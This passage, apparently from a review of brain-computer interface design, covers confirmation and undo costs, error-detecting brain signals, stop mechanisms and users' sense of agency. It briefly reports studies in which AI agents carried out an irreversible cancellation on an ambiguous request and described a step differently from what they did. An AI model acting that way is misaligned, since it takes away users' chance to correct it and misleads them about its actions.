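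In the earliest design, the user had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong. This proved impractical, even though it sounds quicker than editing, since an average sentence takes him about 12 seconds to say. Presumably a decoder that has missed a difficult word once will often miss it again.

### What his ratings can and can't show

The researchers told T15 to rate strictly, so a sentence with "cat" instead of "cats" does not count as correct. He rates a sentence mostly correct if at least two thirds of its words are right, but such a sentence can still badly mislead a listener. One that he rated mostly correct, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", reads fluently, and only T15 knows which words were wrong.

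The user's ratings are probably honest, because mislabelled sentences would make his own decoder worse. He believes he presses the wrong button less than 1% of the time, but 1% would still be about 1,800 sentences, and his estimate can't include errors he didn't notice.

In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, a reviewer asked whether the team had measured how accurate the ratings were. The researchers replied that they didn't know how to do so objectively, since they could not reasonably ask the participant about every imperfect sentence. They had tried something similar in an earlier study, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, which covers 1,189 of his conversational sentences. They could confirm what he had meant in 77.8% of them by asking him, looking at the context and examining the decoded sounds.

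T15 says he began checking every sentence with one mistake after the researchers explained how important this was. A rise in "correct" ratings could therefore partly reflect more careful editing.

Three or four times a week, the user turns the rating step off because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences. Leaving out these sentences hardly changes the average ratings, but there is little evidence of how well the decoder works when he is in a hurry and a mistake could matter most.

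### Other controls T15 can use

Several changes to the system gave T15 more control over what it does with his brain activity:

- **Cursor pausing.** Since day 565 after surgery, the cursor on his personal computer stops whenever he looks at the BCI's own screen. Before that, it could wander or click while he was correcting a sentence.
- **Privacy mode.** Since day 462, he can stop the system from saving any data. It continues to decode, so this mode protects his recordings but doesn't prevent unwanted output.
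- **Word filter.** Since day 484, he can have the system censor swear words. This guards against an embarrassing decoding error but also blocks swearing he intended, so it matters that he can turn the filter off.
- **Speech detection.** The same update let him switch off speech detection altogether. A later one added an animation that shows when the system thinks he is speaking.
- **Click sensitivity.** He can set how much evidence the decoder needs before it clicks. He often raised the sensitivity one step above the default at the start of cursor use and then mostly left it alone.

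T15 had been using the system without researchers present since day 281. On day 412, the team fixed a major bug in the software that recalibrates the speech decoder in the background, and accuracy in personal use rose immediately. Before the fix, he could correct the wrong words one by one, but he could hardly have told from them that recalibration was to blame.

### When it is worth asking

Checking takes time, so a system that asks about everything can be slower than one that sometimes gets things wrong. A simple rule is to ask for confirmation when:

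chance of error × cost of undoing > cost of asking

Suppose a decoder is right 95% of the time and a check takes 2 seconds:

- If a mistake takes 20 seconds to undo, acting without asking costs an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 second. Asking costs 2 seconds, so it isn't worth it.
- If a mistake takes 10 minutes to undo, acting without asking costs an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds, so the system should ask.

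The break-even point is 40 seconds. For participant T15, almost half of whose sentences initially contain an error, it would be about 4 seconds. The rule works best with an error estimate for each output, but confidence scores can be misleading, as the experiments on language models showed.

The idea goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes a program that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. The program could act, ask the user or do nothing, and choosing among three options requires two thresholds. Suppose the user loses 10 seconds if the system does nothing when they wanted the action, answering a question takes 2 seconds, and undoing an unwanted action takes 20 seconds. The system should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%,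 and act if it is above 90%. If undoing the action takes 10 minutes, the upper threshold rises to 99.7%.

An AI copilot that carries out a series of steps also has to decide how often to ask. If each step takes 20 seconds and a mistake spoils everything after it, the cost of undoing grows while nobody checks. With the same 95% accuracy and 2-second check, checking after every step costs an average of 3 seconds per step in checks and repeated work. Checking after every second step costs about 2.5 seconds, and checking only after the sixth costs about 3.6. (This ignores the time spent finding the mistake and any new mistakes made while redoing the work.)

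In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller version of this calculation with 48 people who supervised simulated software agents without a BCI. Scheduling checks with their model cut total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The saving was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but late mistakes took slightly longer to handle than with a single final check. BCI users would probably need fewer checks than the model suggests for mouse users, because each answer takes them longer.

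### When the confirmation is wrong too

The simple rule assumes that every check catches the mistake. In a preliminary test by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials. With a BCI, the software can also misread the user's answer.

Suppose 5% of answers come out wrong, whether the user meant yes or no. This is what happens to 10,000 outputs from the 95% accurate decoder:

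| | System receives "yes" | System receives "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Output was right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Output was wrong | 25 | 475 |

Only one approved output in 362 is now wrong, but half of the rejected outputs are right. When a user rejects an output, the system should therefore offer it again alongside the alternatives.

These errors also make asking for confirmation less worthwhile. If repeating a wrongly rejected output takes 10 seconds, asking saves time only when undoing a wrong output would take more than 52 seconds, up from 40. With 20% of answers wrong, that threshold rises to about 98 seconds. Asking is therefore still not worthwhile when undoing takes 20 seconds, but it is when undoing takes 10 minutes.

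This calculation assumes that errors in the user's answers are unrelated to errors in the decoded output. That assumption is fair for T15 as long as he confirms with his eyes, because drift in his neural signals doesn't affect the eye tracker. If ALS weakens his eye control, he can operate the same buttons with the neural cursor. But then the sentence and the approval would both come from the same electrodes, so a period of poor signal could cause errors in both.

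In her later years with the implant, the woman in Utrecht used it mainly to call a caregiver, according to *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. The caregiver then asked closed questions, which the woman answered without the implant, by moving the corner of her mouth. A false call brought the caregiver to her bed unnecessarily, but it could not by itself lead to the wrong medication.

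Designers also have to decide how the system should interpret a lack of response. In *RSVP Keyboard with Inquiry Preview*, Peters, Celik and colleagues tested an EEG speller that shows a set of letters before flashing them one at a time. In one mode, the user presses a switch if the letter they want is in the set. In the other, they press it if the letter is missing, so doing nothing counts as approval. The software assumes that 5% of responses are wrong, so it multiplies each letter's probability by 0.95 if the letter fits the response and by 0.05 if it doesn't, instead of ruling any letter out.

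Treating silence as approval is reasonable for a letter but would be dangerous for a payment, because the system would count a sleeping user as having approved it. The robot that cut the pastry also treated a pause as permission to continue.

In the speller study, the 24 participants without disabilities tended to type more slowly, and often less accurately, when the preview and switch were added. One man with incomplete locked-in syndrome, who can make only a few movements, typed fastest and most accurately with them but still preferred the version without them.

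### Speaking without a review step

T15 can read a sentence before anyone hears it, but he would rather have a system that turns his brain activity directly into a voice. That is one of the three improvements he most wants, along with making the system portable and wireless. His favourite time of day is when his daughter comes home from school, often with a loud friend. Editing a sentence by correcting individual words takes him 46 seconds on average, which is too slow for a conversation like that.

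If the system spoke each word as soon as it was decoded, participant T15 could not edit a sentence before people heard it. The software can now use the end of a sentence to revise its guess about the beginning, but it could not change words already spoken. T15 would also have to rate sentences afterwards for the decoder to keep learning from them.

The review step also keeps the system from speaking false detections aloud. The *Peer Review File* reports 3,714 "sentences" that the system decoded when T15 seemed to be tired or asleep, judging by the lack of eye-tracking data. He may have meant some of them if he was only tired. The current system only shows the rest as nonsense on a screen, but a direct voice system could speak them in the middle of the night.

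T15 should be able to choose for each conversation whether to review his sentences before they are spoken, as he can already choose when to skip rating. In a family conversation, he could speak at once and correct mistakes after hearing them, as people with working voices do. The confirmation rule would favour this because saying "no, I meant Tuesday" takes only a few seconds. The case for speaking at once is weaker when he is telling a nurse which drug he is allergic to, because the nurse may not notice a fluent mistake and may act on it before he can correct it.

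### Irreversible actions

A wrong sentence on a screen does no harm until somebody relies on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper about software agents, distinguishes a chatbot's mistakes, which the user can see and discard, from an agent's actions, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a record. An early mistaken action can limit how the user can repair it later.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking for approval before irreversible actions and generally not asking before reversible ones. The confirmation rule leads to the same policy, since no amount of effort can undo an irreversible action. Asking for approval needn't be much of a burden. T15 estimates that he sends 20 to 30 one-line messages a day, so a 2-second check on each would take him a minute at most. The greater risk is that after hundreds of correct messages he would approve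 them without reading them.

A system has to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request before acting on it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one set of runs where an agent went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other possible match in 63% of its final messages, too late for the user to change the outcome.

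The question also has to show the action the system is about to take. The most common agent error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary test was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and the step itself. In one case, the activity list showed that the agent had clicked 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. A user who approved the description would have approved the wrong date. For the woman with the angry draft to her brother, a useful confirmation would show his name, the full text and the word "send", because "Continue?" could also mean that the copilot was about to open the draft.

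Delaying some irreversible actions gives users time to cancel them. A mail program, for example, might wait five seconds before sending a message. T15 could probably cancel in that time with his eye tracker if he was already watching the screen. Someone using an EEG speller like MindChat could not, because one selection takes about six seconds.

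## How brain signals can flag or stop a wrong action

A user who is too slow to press "cancel" may still have noticed the mistake, and noticing it produces an error-related potential, the brain response that can also guide recalibration. In EEG, it usually appears within about half a second after the user sees a machine make a mistake. The user doesn't have to do anything to produce it, so a second decoder can run alongside the main one to detect it.

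According to *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, when the system detects an error, it can cancel the command before it finishes, reverse it afterwards, or refit the main decoder to make the mistake less likely. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the same kind of feedback to train a robot.

Researchers train an error detector like any other decoder, using brain activity recorded after actions they know were right or wrong. In live use, the detector intervenes when its score for "wrong" passes a threshold. As in a click detector, the choice of threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses.

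The brain responds differently to a wrong letter than to a cursor that veers off course, and surprising events can evoke a similar response even when nothing has gone wrong. Producing commands could also make error responses harder to detect. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* tested this with an EEG speller that people controlled by imagining movements. Detection accuracy was 74% when they watched continuous feedback and 78% when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. The detector ran on recordings, so it didn't correct errors while people were using the speller.

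### From monkeys to people with implants

Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017) reported the first live error correction using electrodes in the motor cortex, in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*. Two monkeys steered a cursor to squares on a grid, as if typing. The team made the task hard enough that the monkeys failed about one trial in five, but not so hard that they came to expect failure.

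The detector identified whether a selection was right with 96% accuracy shortly after the trial and 84% before it ended. The 84% figure may be less impressive than it looks, because assuming every selection was right would have been accurate about 80% of the time. Undoing or preventing errors in real time improved performance, even with a ReFIT decoder. Stanford, which offers the method for licensing, puts the gain in typing rate at 20%.

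In *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023) tried stopping movements partway through by setting the finger velocity to zero when their detector found an error. This helped one of the monkeys stop on the target.

In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) found similar signals in two human BrainGate participants. On stored recordings, they detected 70% to 85% of errors and wrongly flagged 0% to 3% of correct selections.

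*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes a live test in three men with spinal cord injuries. The detector treated any movement away from the target as an error. When it found one, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30%, so the user could still see where it was going and correct it.

The results depended on how well each man could already steer. One man improved on every measure. Another had hit only about 37% of targets without help; he hit more with the detector on, but his paths were no straighter. The third already hit nearly all his targets and gained less. All three rated the task easier with the detector on. A detector fitted to the plain cursor task also helped one man drag objects and another hold a virtual cup under an ice dispenser.

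The men's neural activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor went off course. The team suggests that the men could foresee the error, because their neural activity just before it resembled their activity during the error. But the two periods would also look alike if a lapse in the neural signal caused the error and continued through it. The activity carried less information about the intended direction in both periods, which is consistent with a lapse.

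Slowing the cursor is useful either way, but the difference matters for copilots. A detector that picks up a user's lapses won't react when the user steers well but the software moves the arm to the wrong object.

#### A racing game that undoes mistakes

In November 2026, Weger and colleagues published a live test that used signals from elsewhere in the brain. The ten participants had electrodes implanted to monitor their epilepsy. They played a racing game, changing lanes with real grasping movements. According to the study's preprint, *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, error activity began in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

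Two participants played a driving game with a detector that returned the car to its old lane when it detected a mistake. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 75% of unwanted lane changes and flagged about 5% of intended ones. Performance improved when the team pooled the two players' trials, but the players didn't benefit equally. Players had three to four seconds to react to an obstacle, so a correction one second late could still save the car.

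The detector covered only lane changes that should not have happened. The researchers left out cases where a player tried to change lanes and the car stayed in its lane, because they could not time those errors reliably.

### Fifty wrong actions in a thousand

When errors are rare, a detector can catch most of them and still interrupt the user mostly when nothing is wrong. Suppose a BCI carries out 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and the detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct actions. It stops 40 wrong actions and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about 70% of its interventions are false alarms.

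With the same 50 errors, other detectors would do this:

| Errors caught | Correct actions flagged | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 |
| 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 |
| 70% | 3% | 35 | About 29 |

The last row uses the worse end of both ranges from the two BrainGate participants. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% improves the balance much more than catching every error, which barely improves it.

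Whether the first detector is worth using depends on the consequences of false alarms and of wrong actions. If the user loses 5 seconds repeating the command after each false alarm, 95 false alarms waste 475 seconds. Catching 40 errors makes up for that only if each would have taken more than about 12 seconds to fix. Cleaning up a spilled drink would take that long, but correcting a wrong letter usually wouldn't.

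The balance is worse when the system reverses actions automatically and reversing a right action produces a wrong one, as with a switch that is either on or off. BCI, Decoded gives the condition for reversal to reduce the number of errors:

initial error rate > false-alarm rate / (detection rate + false-alarm rate)

For the first detector, that is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. At an initial error rate of 5%, automatic reversal would raise the number of wrong results from 50 to 105 per 1,000, because it would miss 10 errors and create 95 new ones. As the main decoder improves, an unchanged error detector can start to create more errors than it corrects.

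Error responses in EEG also tend to be clearer when errors are rare, which is when false alarms matter most.

Whether an error detector checks words or sentences can matter as much as its accuracy. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that neural activity let a speech BCI identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy. Suppose a detector caught 86% of errors and passed 86% of correct output. When T15, the man with ALS, silently mouthed sentences in the copying task, about 35 words in 1,000 were wrong. The detector would flag about 30 of the wrong words, along with 135 correct ones. But almost half of his sentences at home need some correction, so among 1,000 sentences it would flag about 400 that need correction and 75 that don't. The detector would be poor at deleting words, but it could be useful for opening the correction screen for a sentence.

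A gentle response also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the Pittsburgh team's detector wrongly slows a cursor moving at 5 cm/s for a tenth of a second, the cursor travels about a third of a centimetre less than it would have.

*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that combine EEG with other sensors. EEG can improve decisions on average but make some of them worse, so the method measures how much EEG reduces the prediction error for each decision. A second measure uses randomly mismatched EEG to check whether the gain comes from the brain activity belonging to that decision.

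### A wrong goal or a wrong method

*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, October 2026) describes a system that uses EEG to detect when an AI has misunderstood its user. The article is based on *Neural Value Alignment*, which Xin Xu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026.

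The team recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. KAIST says the brain responded differently to an AI pursuing the wrong goal than to one pursuing the right goal in an unexpected way. For example, if a thirsty woman wants a glass of water, a robot that brings her phone has the wrong goal, while one that brings a bottle of water has the right goal but an unexpected method. If the EEG showed the wrong-goal response, the AI would search for another goal. If it showed the unexpected-method response, the AI would keep the goal and change its method.

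A copilot could use this distinction, because a plain error signal doesn't show what to do instead. But the team has shown the correction only in simulation, where the AI adapted to sudden changes in the person's goal faster than with existing methods. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracy of the EEG decoder.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how well EEG can distinguish responses to bad results from responses to surprising ones. The woman might be surprised by the bottle but prefer it, and the robot would then be taking away something she wanted.

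### Cancelling a movement the computer has predicted

Error signals come after the machine has acted, or at best just before. A system could also respond earlier, to brain activity that precedes the user's own movement. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel a movement once this activity has begun.

EEG over the motor areas begins to shift slowly more than a second before a voluntary movement. This shift is called the readiness potential, and researchers have long argued about whether a person can cancel the movement once it has begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, by the group that ran the experiment, describes it as a duel between a person and a computer:

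1. Each of ten people had a button on the floor. Pressing it while a light was green won a point, and pressing it after the light turned red lost one. They chose when to press.
2. At first, the light turned red at random times. The team used EEG from this stage to train a classifier to predict presses.
3. The computer then turned the light red whenever it predicted a press. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the foot muscles became active.

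With the predictor on, people beat the computer in about a third of trials. In about 20% they pressed despite the red light, and in about 15% they began to move but stopped before pressing. In the rest, the light turned red and they made no visible movement.

Those last trials are ambiguous, since the computer might have predicted a movement that the person wasn't preparing. The team therefore let the computer make some predictions without changing the light. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. When the light did change that early, people almost never went on to move, which suggests that they had cancelled a movement. At least some of the ambiguous trials also contained a separate EEG sign of movement preparation.

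The team estimated that the point of no return was about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity. If the light changed later than that, people could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. Researchers have found similar limits for other movements. Neuroscience News' *Why We Can’t Always Stop What We’ve Started* reports that people can usually cancel a planned eye movement within 100 milliseconds but not after 200. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people could halt a partly started movement until the force on a sensor crossed a threshold.

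The result means that users can still cancel a movement after a readiness potential appears, so a BCI that acts as soon as it detects one will carry out some actions that the user would have cancelled. The Berlin group warns against triggering critical actions this way, because acting sooner takes away the user's chance to reconsider. The group adds that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify in a single case.

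Waiting for a later signal leaves less time to cancel the action. *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex* reports that implanted electrodes can reveal a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before movement, by which time people say they know they have decided. That is still slightly before the Berlin group's limit, although the two experiments used different recordings and tasks.

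People in the duel cancelled in response to a light, so it doesn't measure how often they change their minds unprompted. Its 200-millisecond point of no return also applies to a foot movement, which depends on nerves and muscles that take time to respond. For a paralysed person using a BCI, the point of no return is different and depends on the device, since a robot arm can stop halfway to a glass but an email can't be recalled once it is sent.

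### How long a veto takes

To stop a machine that is already moving, the user must see the wrong action, decide to stop it, give a signal that the system detects, and wait for the device to halt. No study cited here measures the time for the whole sequence in a BCI user, but it can be roughly estimated from the times for individual steps.

The table assumes 0.5 seconds to see and decide, 0.1 seconds to press a switch, 0.2 seconds for a robot arm to brake, and a speed of 10 cm/s. The gaze time comes from T15's eye tracker, and the click time from Candrea and colleagues' click detector.

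| Stop signal | Time to detect it | Total | Distance the arm travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 8 cm |
| Error detector using the first second after the mistake | 1 s, including seeing it | 1.2 s | 12 cm |
| Looking at a stop button | 0.5–1 s | 1.2–1.7 s | 12–17 cm |
| Neural click | 0.68–0.93 s | 1.4–1.6 s | 14–16 cm |

The error detector saves the user from deciding, but it needs time to collect evidence. All of these signals would come too late if the user noticed the mistake when the gripper was 5 cm from the wrong object. Slowing the arm to 2 cm/s near objects would cut the distance it travels before a neural click stops it to about 3 cm, but would also make every correct grasp slower.

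The brain's error response also starts only once the mistake becomes visible. If an arm starts out heading between two objects, the user may not be able to tell which one it will reach for until it is quite close.

### Stop signals from outside the decoder

A physical switch is the best way to stop the device for anyone who can press it reliably, because it is fast and doesn't depend on the decoder. If it were wired directly to the motors, it would work even if the BCI's software froze.

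Users can also reject a system's mistakes with a muscle they still control. In *NOIR 2.0*, the participant rejected wrong readings by tensing their jaw. Eating or talking could set off a jaw signal by accident, and ALS can take away control of the muscle that someone relies on, so carers need to keep checking that the signal works.

Many people who can't use a switch, including T15, can still use their gaze. But the user has to look away from the arm to find the stop button, and the eye tracker has to detect their eyes. T15 sometimes sits too far from his tracker for this to work. If closing both eyes for a second stopped the arm, the user wouldn't have to look for a button, but the system would have to distinguish this signal from tiredness.

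A caregiver can cut the power without any signal from the user, so this is the only stop described here that still works if the user falls asleep or loses all movement. However, the caregiver has to be in the room and watching, and sees only the action, not what the user intended. They would notice an arm heading for the user's face, but probably not a fluent message with the wrong meaning.

*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* notes that many intended users lack the abilities needed to use extra channels for correcting errors. A spare brain signal for "undo" is hard to find in EEG, as with the UCLA decoder, and adding another mental task makes all the tasks harder to tell apart.

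### When the same decoder has to read "stop"

A stop command that passes through the main decoder is most likely to fail when the user needs it. Suppose a BCI's signal is bad 5% of the time. During those periods, half of its actions are wrong and it misses 80% of stop commands. The rest of the time, 1% of its actions are wrong and it misses 5% of stop commands.

If engineers tested the stop command at random moments, it would work 91% of the time. But about 35 of every 1,000 actions would be wrong, 25 of those would fall in the bad periods, and the user would fail to stop about 20 of the 35. A separate switch that was also 91% reliable but didn't depend on the neural signal would fail to stop only about three.

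A separate error detector can still fail along with the cursor decoder. The Pittsburgh team's detector used the same motor arrays as its cursor decoder, so a loose connector would disable both. Both also needed recalibration every day. With electrodes in another region, such as the insula, the detector would keep working if a motor array failed, but not if the computer that processes both signals crashed.

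A user who has no other way to stop a device is better protected if the device needs stopping less often. A robot arm could move only while the user keeps trying to move it, so losing the signal would also stop the arm. This fails if signal drift makes resting activity resemble an attempt to move, as with the cursor that moved at 5 cm/s while its user rested. The arm would therefore also need a limit on how far it can move before the user has to confirm again.

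Designers can also block irreversible actions unless a caregiver is present, or have the system ask for confirmation twice, several minutes apart, so that a single burst of noise can't produce both answers. The wait is reasonable when changing a medication order, though tedious when sending an email.

A stop command is safe only if it leaves the device in a safe state. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is, but an exoskeleton that freezes mid-step may drop its user, so it has to finish the step before stopping.

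## Whether users can tell their own actions from the machine's

To confirm, correct or stop a machine's action, users have to judge what the machine has done. They can usually see when a robot arm goes to the wrong object, but when it goes to the right one, they may not be able to tell whether it followed their brain activity or a copilot's guess.

A user's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action, can be wrong in two ways. She may claim an action she didn't cause, which is called an illusion of control, or cause an action without feeling that she did, which is called automatism. *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, by Vlek, van Acken and colleagues, discusses both.

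### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people whether they caused an action, or how much control they felt. But as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes, participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants. They also answer after seeing whether the action succeeded, which can influence what they say.

The other common measure uses perceived time. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval. People tend to perceive a shorter interval when they press voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, moves their finger. Researchers therefore treat shorter estimates as a sign of stronger agency.

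This avoids asking about authorship, but it may measure perceived causation instead. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites research suggesting that the interval shrinks because people see one event as the cause of the other, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, a robot's keypress and the tone it causes could seem close together no matter who moved the robot.

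People's time estimates often don't match how much control they report feeling. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), 27 people pressed a key with their own finger and then with a robotic hand, which they controlled through EEG by imagining a movement. Their time estimates were unrelated to how much control they felt over the robotic hand. A second study with new participants found a relation, but either measure explained only about 1% of the variation in the other. In virtual reality, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) found a relation when the effect came 200 milliseconds after the action, but not at 400 or 600.

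### Delayed, reversed and random cursors

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, tested what happens when a cursor stops following its user. Fifteen healthy people, in two groups, learned to move a cursor left or right through EEG by imagining clasping the left or right hand. In the main experiment, an arrow told them which way to go, and after each trial they said whether they had felt in control. They said yes in:

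- 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoder normally
- 58% when it followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late
- 20% to 34% when it moved in the opposite direction to the decoder's output, depending on the delay
- 39% when it moved at random, although this varied widely between people.

Participants claimed as their own about two in five of the movements that had nothing to do with their brain activity, and denied making about one in six of those that did. Some of those denials may have been reasonable, since the decoder made mistakes.

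Delays of up to a second made no significant difference. The software already averaged the EEG over the previous second, so participants were used to some lag.

Their answers depended mainly on where the cursor went. Participants became more likely than not to claim control once the cursor had moved in the instructed direction for roughly two thirds of the trial. After the team accounted for this, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. If the decoder misread an attempt and the reversal happened to correct it, participants tended to claim control.

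Caspar and colleagues' results seem to suggest otherwise. Participants felt more control when their decoders were more accurate, although nobody had told them their scores. Accuracy explained about 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second. But with an accurate decoder, users can see the robotic hand move when they want it to. They may therefore have a fair idea of how well a BCI works for them in general and still be unable to tell whether they or the machine caused a particular movement.

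People can even feel in control when no brain signal reaches the machine. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, told 36 people that an EEG cap let them close a virtual third hand, which appeared on the table between their own. The EEG wasn't connected, and the hand closed in 80% of trials regardless of their brain activity. Participants still reported strong feelings of control.

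The deception works partly because EEG control is slow. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) used it with 30 people who imagined squeezing their right hand. In two thirds of the trials, a virtual hand closed 3 to 5.5 seconds after the cue, regardless of the person's brain activity. Real control took about as long, so the team considered it hard to tell apart from the preset movements.

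### When his own hand did the opposite

Implants are faster and more accurate, and some move the user's own body. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, tested a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury who had used an implant for two years. The decoder identified which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce that movement. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual one in its place.

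The team could make either hand do the opposite of what he had attempted, such as opening instead of closing. Then they asked whether he had caused the movement:

| Movement he felt | Movement he saw | "Yes, I caused it" |
|---|---|---|
| As attempted | As attempted | 100% |
| As attempted | Opposite | 69% |
| Opposite | As attempted | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

The participant was very good at rejecting a movement that looked and felt wrong. But when the screen showed the right movement while his own hand did the opposite, he claimed the movement as his about half the time. He could sense the position of his wrist but not of his fingers, so someone with more feeling in the hand might do better. When his hand did what he attempted but the screen showed the wrong movement, he disowned the movement almost a third of the time.

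Bertoni and colleagues later reanalysed the mixed trials. The participant's answers depended partly on the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the hand moved, and so before he had any feedback. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the same action can feel like his own at one time and not at another.

Serino and colleagues found that activity in their participant's motor cortex differed between movements he claimed and movements he disowned. Once they removed the effects of the feedback and the type of movement, though, this activity predicted at most 3% of the variation in his ratings. Even a perfect neural measure of the sense of agency would have the same limit as asking him, because it would show only whether he felt he had caused a movement, and he could be mistaken.

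The timing measure gave mixed results in the same man. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025), closing his hand around a ball set off a tone. He perceived the movement about 0.17 seconds earlier when he had intended it than when the stimulator moved his hand without his intending it. His estimate of the tone's timing did not change significantly, so the usual attraction in perceived time between an action and its effect appeared only partly.

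### Help that feels like skill

If people judge authorship by results, a copilot that improves the results should make them feel more in control. Some evidence supports this. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which people controlled a robotic avatar with an 80% success rate and rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added fake successes to raise the success rate to 90%, the agency rating rose to 4.6. The paper also describes a study in which flattering feedback helped people who were bad at producing the right brain signals but made good performers worse.

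*Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (2021) tested something close to a copilot, but with ordinary hand movements. In virtual reality, participants saw their hand halfway between its real position and where it should have been, and their sense of agency increased. A copilot with a machine's share of 0.5 likewise gives equal weight to the user's commands and its own.

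Help that users notice can have the opposite effect. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which people became frustrated when the system was obviously steering, and a study in which users preferred more control even though a more autonomous system can perform better. Similarly, the man with incomplete locked-in syndrome preferred to type without the letter preview, although he typed best with it. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven users of an EEG headset felt only partial or low control. One said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it."

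A user can reasonably give up some speed for control, because she may care about doing something herself and can correct a movement more easily while she is still steering. But designers who want satisfied users have a reason to hide the machine's assistance, since hiding it could make her feel more in control while she has less. I would be wary of any satisfaction score for a copilot whose users can't see when it is helping. A simple indicator could show how much the machine is contributing, and the user could turn it off if she didn't want to know.

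### How much approval proves

Suppose half of a cursor's movements follow the user's signals and half are random, and the user is asked whether she caused a particular movement. If she answers like the average participant in Evans and colleagues' experiment, a "yes" raises the probability that she caused it from 50% to only 68%, and a "no" lowers it to 21%.

A good copilot makes it harder for users to tell their own actions from the machine's. Random movements often look wrong, so the user has reason to disown them. If the copilot nearly always goes where she wants, she will approve nearly everything, and her approval will be almost no evidence that the decoder read her intent correctly.

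Her approval is still useful evidence about the result. If she wanted the glass and says the arm brought the right object, the software can reasonably record "glass" as her goal and use it for recalibration. It shouldn't record that the decoder was right, because the decoder may have indicated the phone while the copilot inferred the glass from context. As the neural signal drifts, the copilot could take over more of the work without the user noticing, until she wants something it doesn't predict. Engineers can catch this by scoring the decoder's output separately and occasionally testing the decoder with the copilot off.

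### Who is responsible for a harmful action

How responsible people feel for an action is a poor guide to whether they are responsible for it. Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues (2020), in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*, had 29 women move a virtual arm to press buttons, and asked whether they felt that they had broken objects such as a vase. The women intended the same action whether they controlled the arm by imagining the movement or by looking at a flickering button, but their sense of agency was stronger when they imagined moving. Those with more activity in the brain's sensorimotor areas also tended to report more agency and responsibility. It would be odd, though, to blame someone less for breaking a real vase because she had selected the action by looking at a button.

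A woman might direct her robot arm towards a glass, and the arm might knock hot tea over a visitor while following a path the copilot chose.

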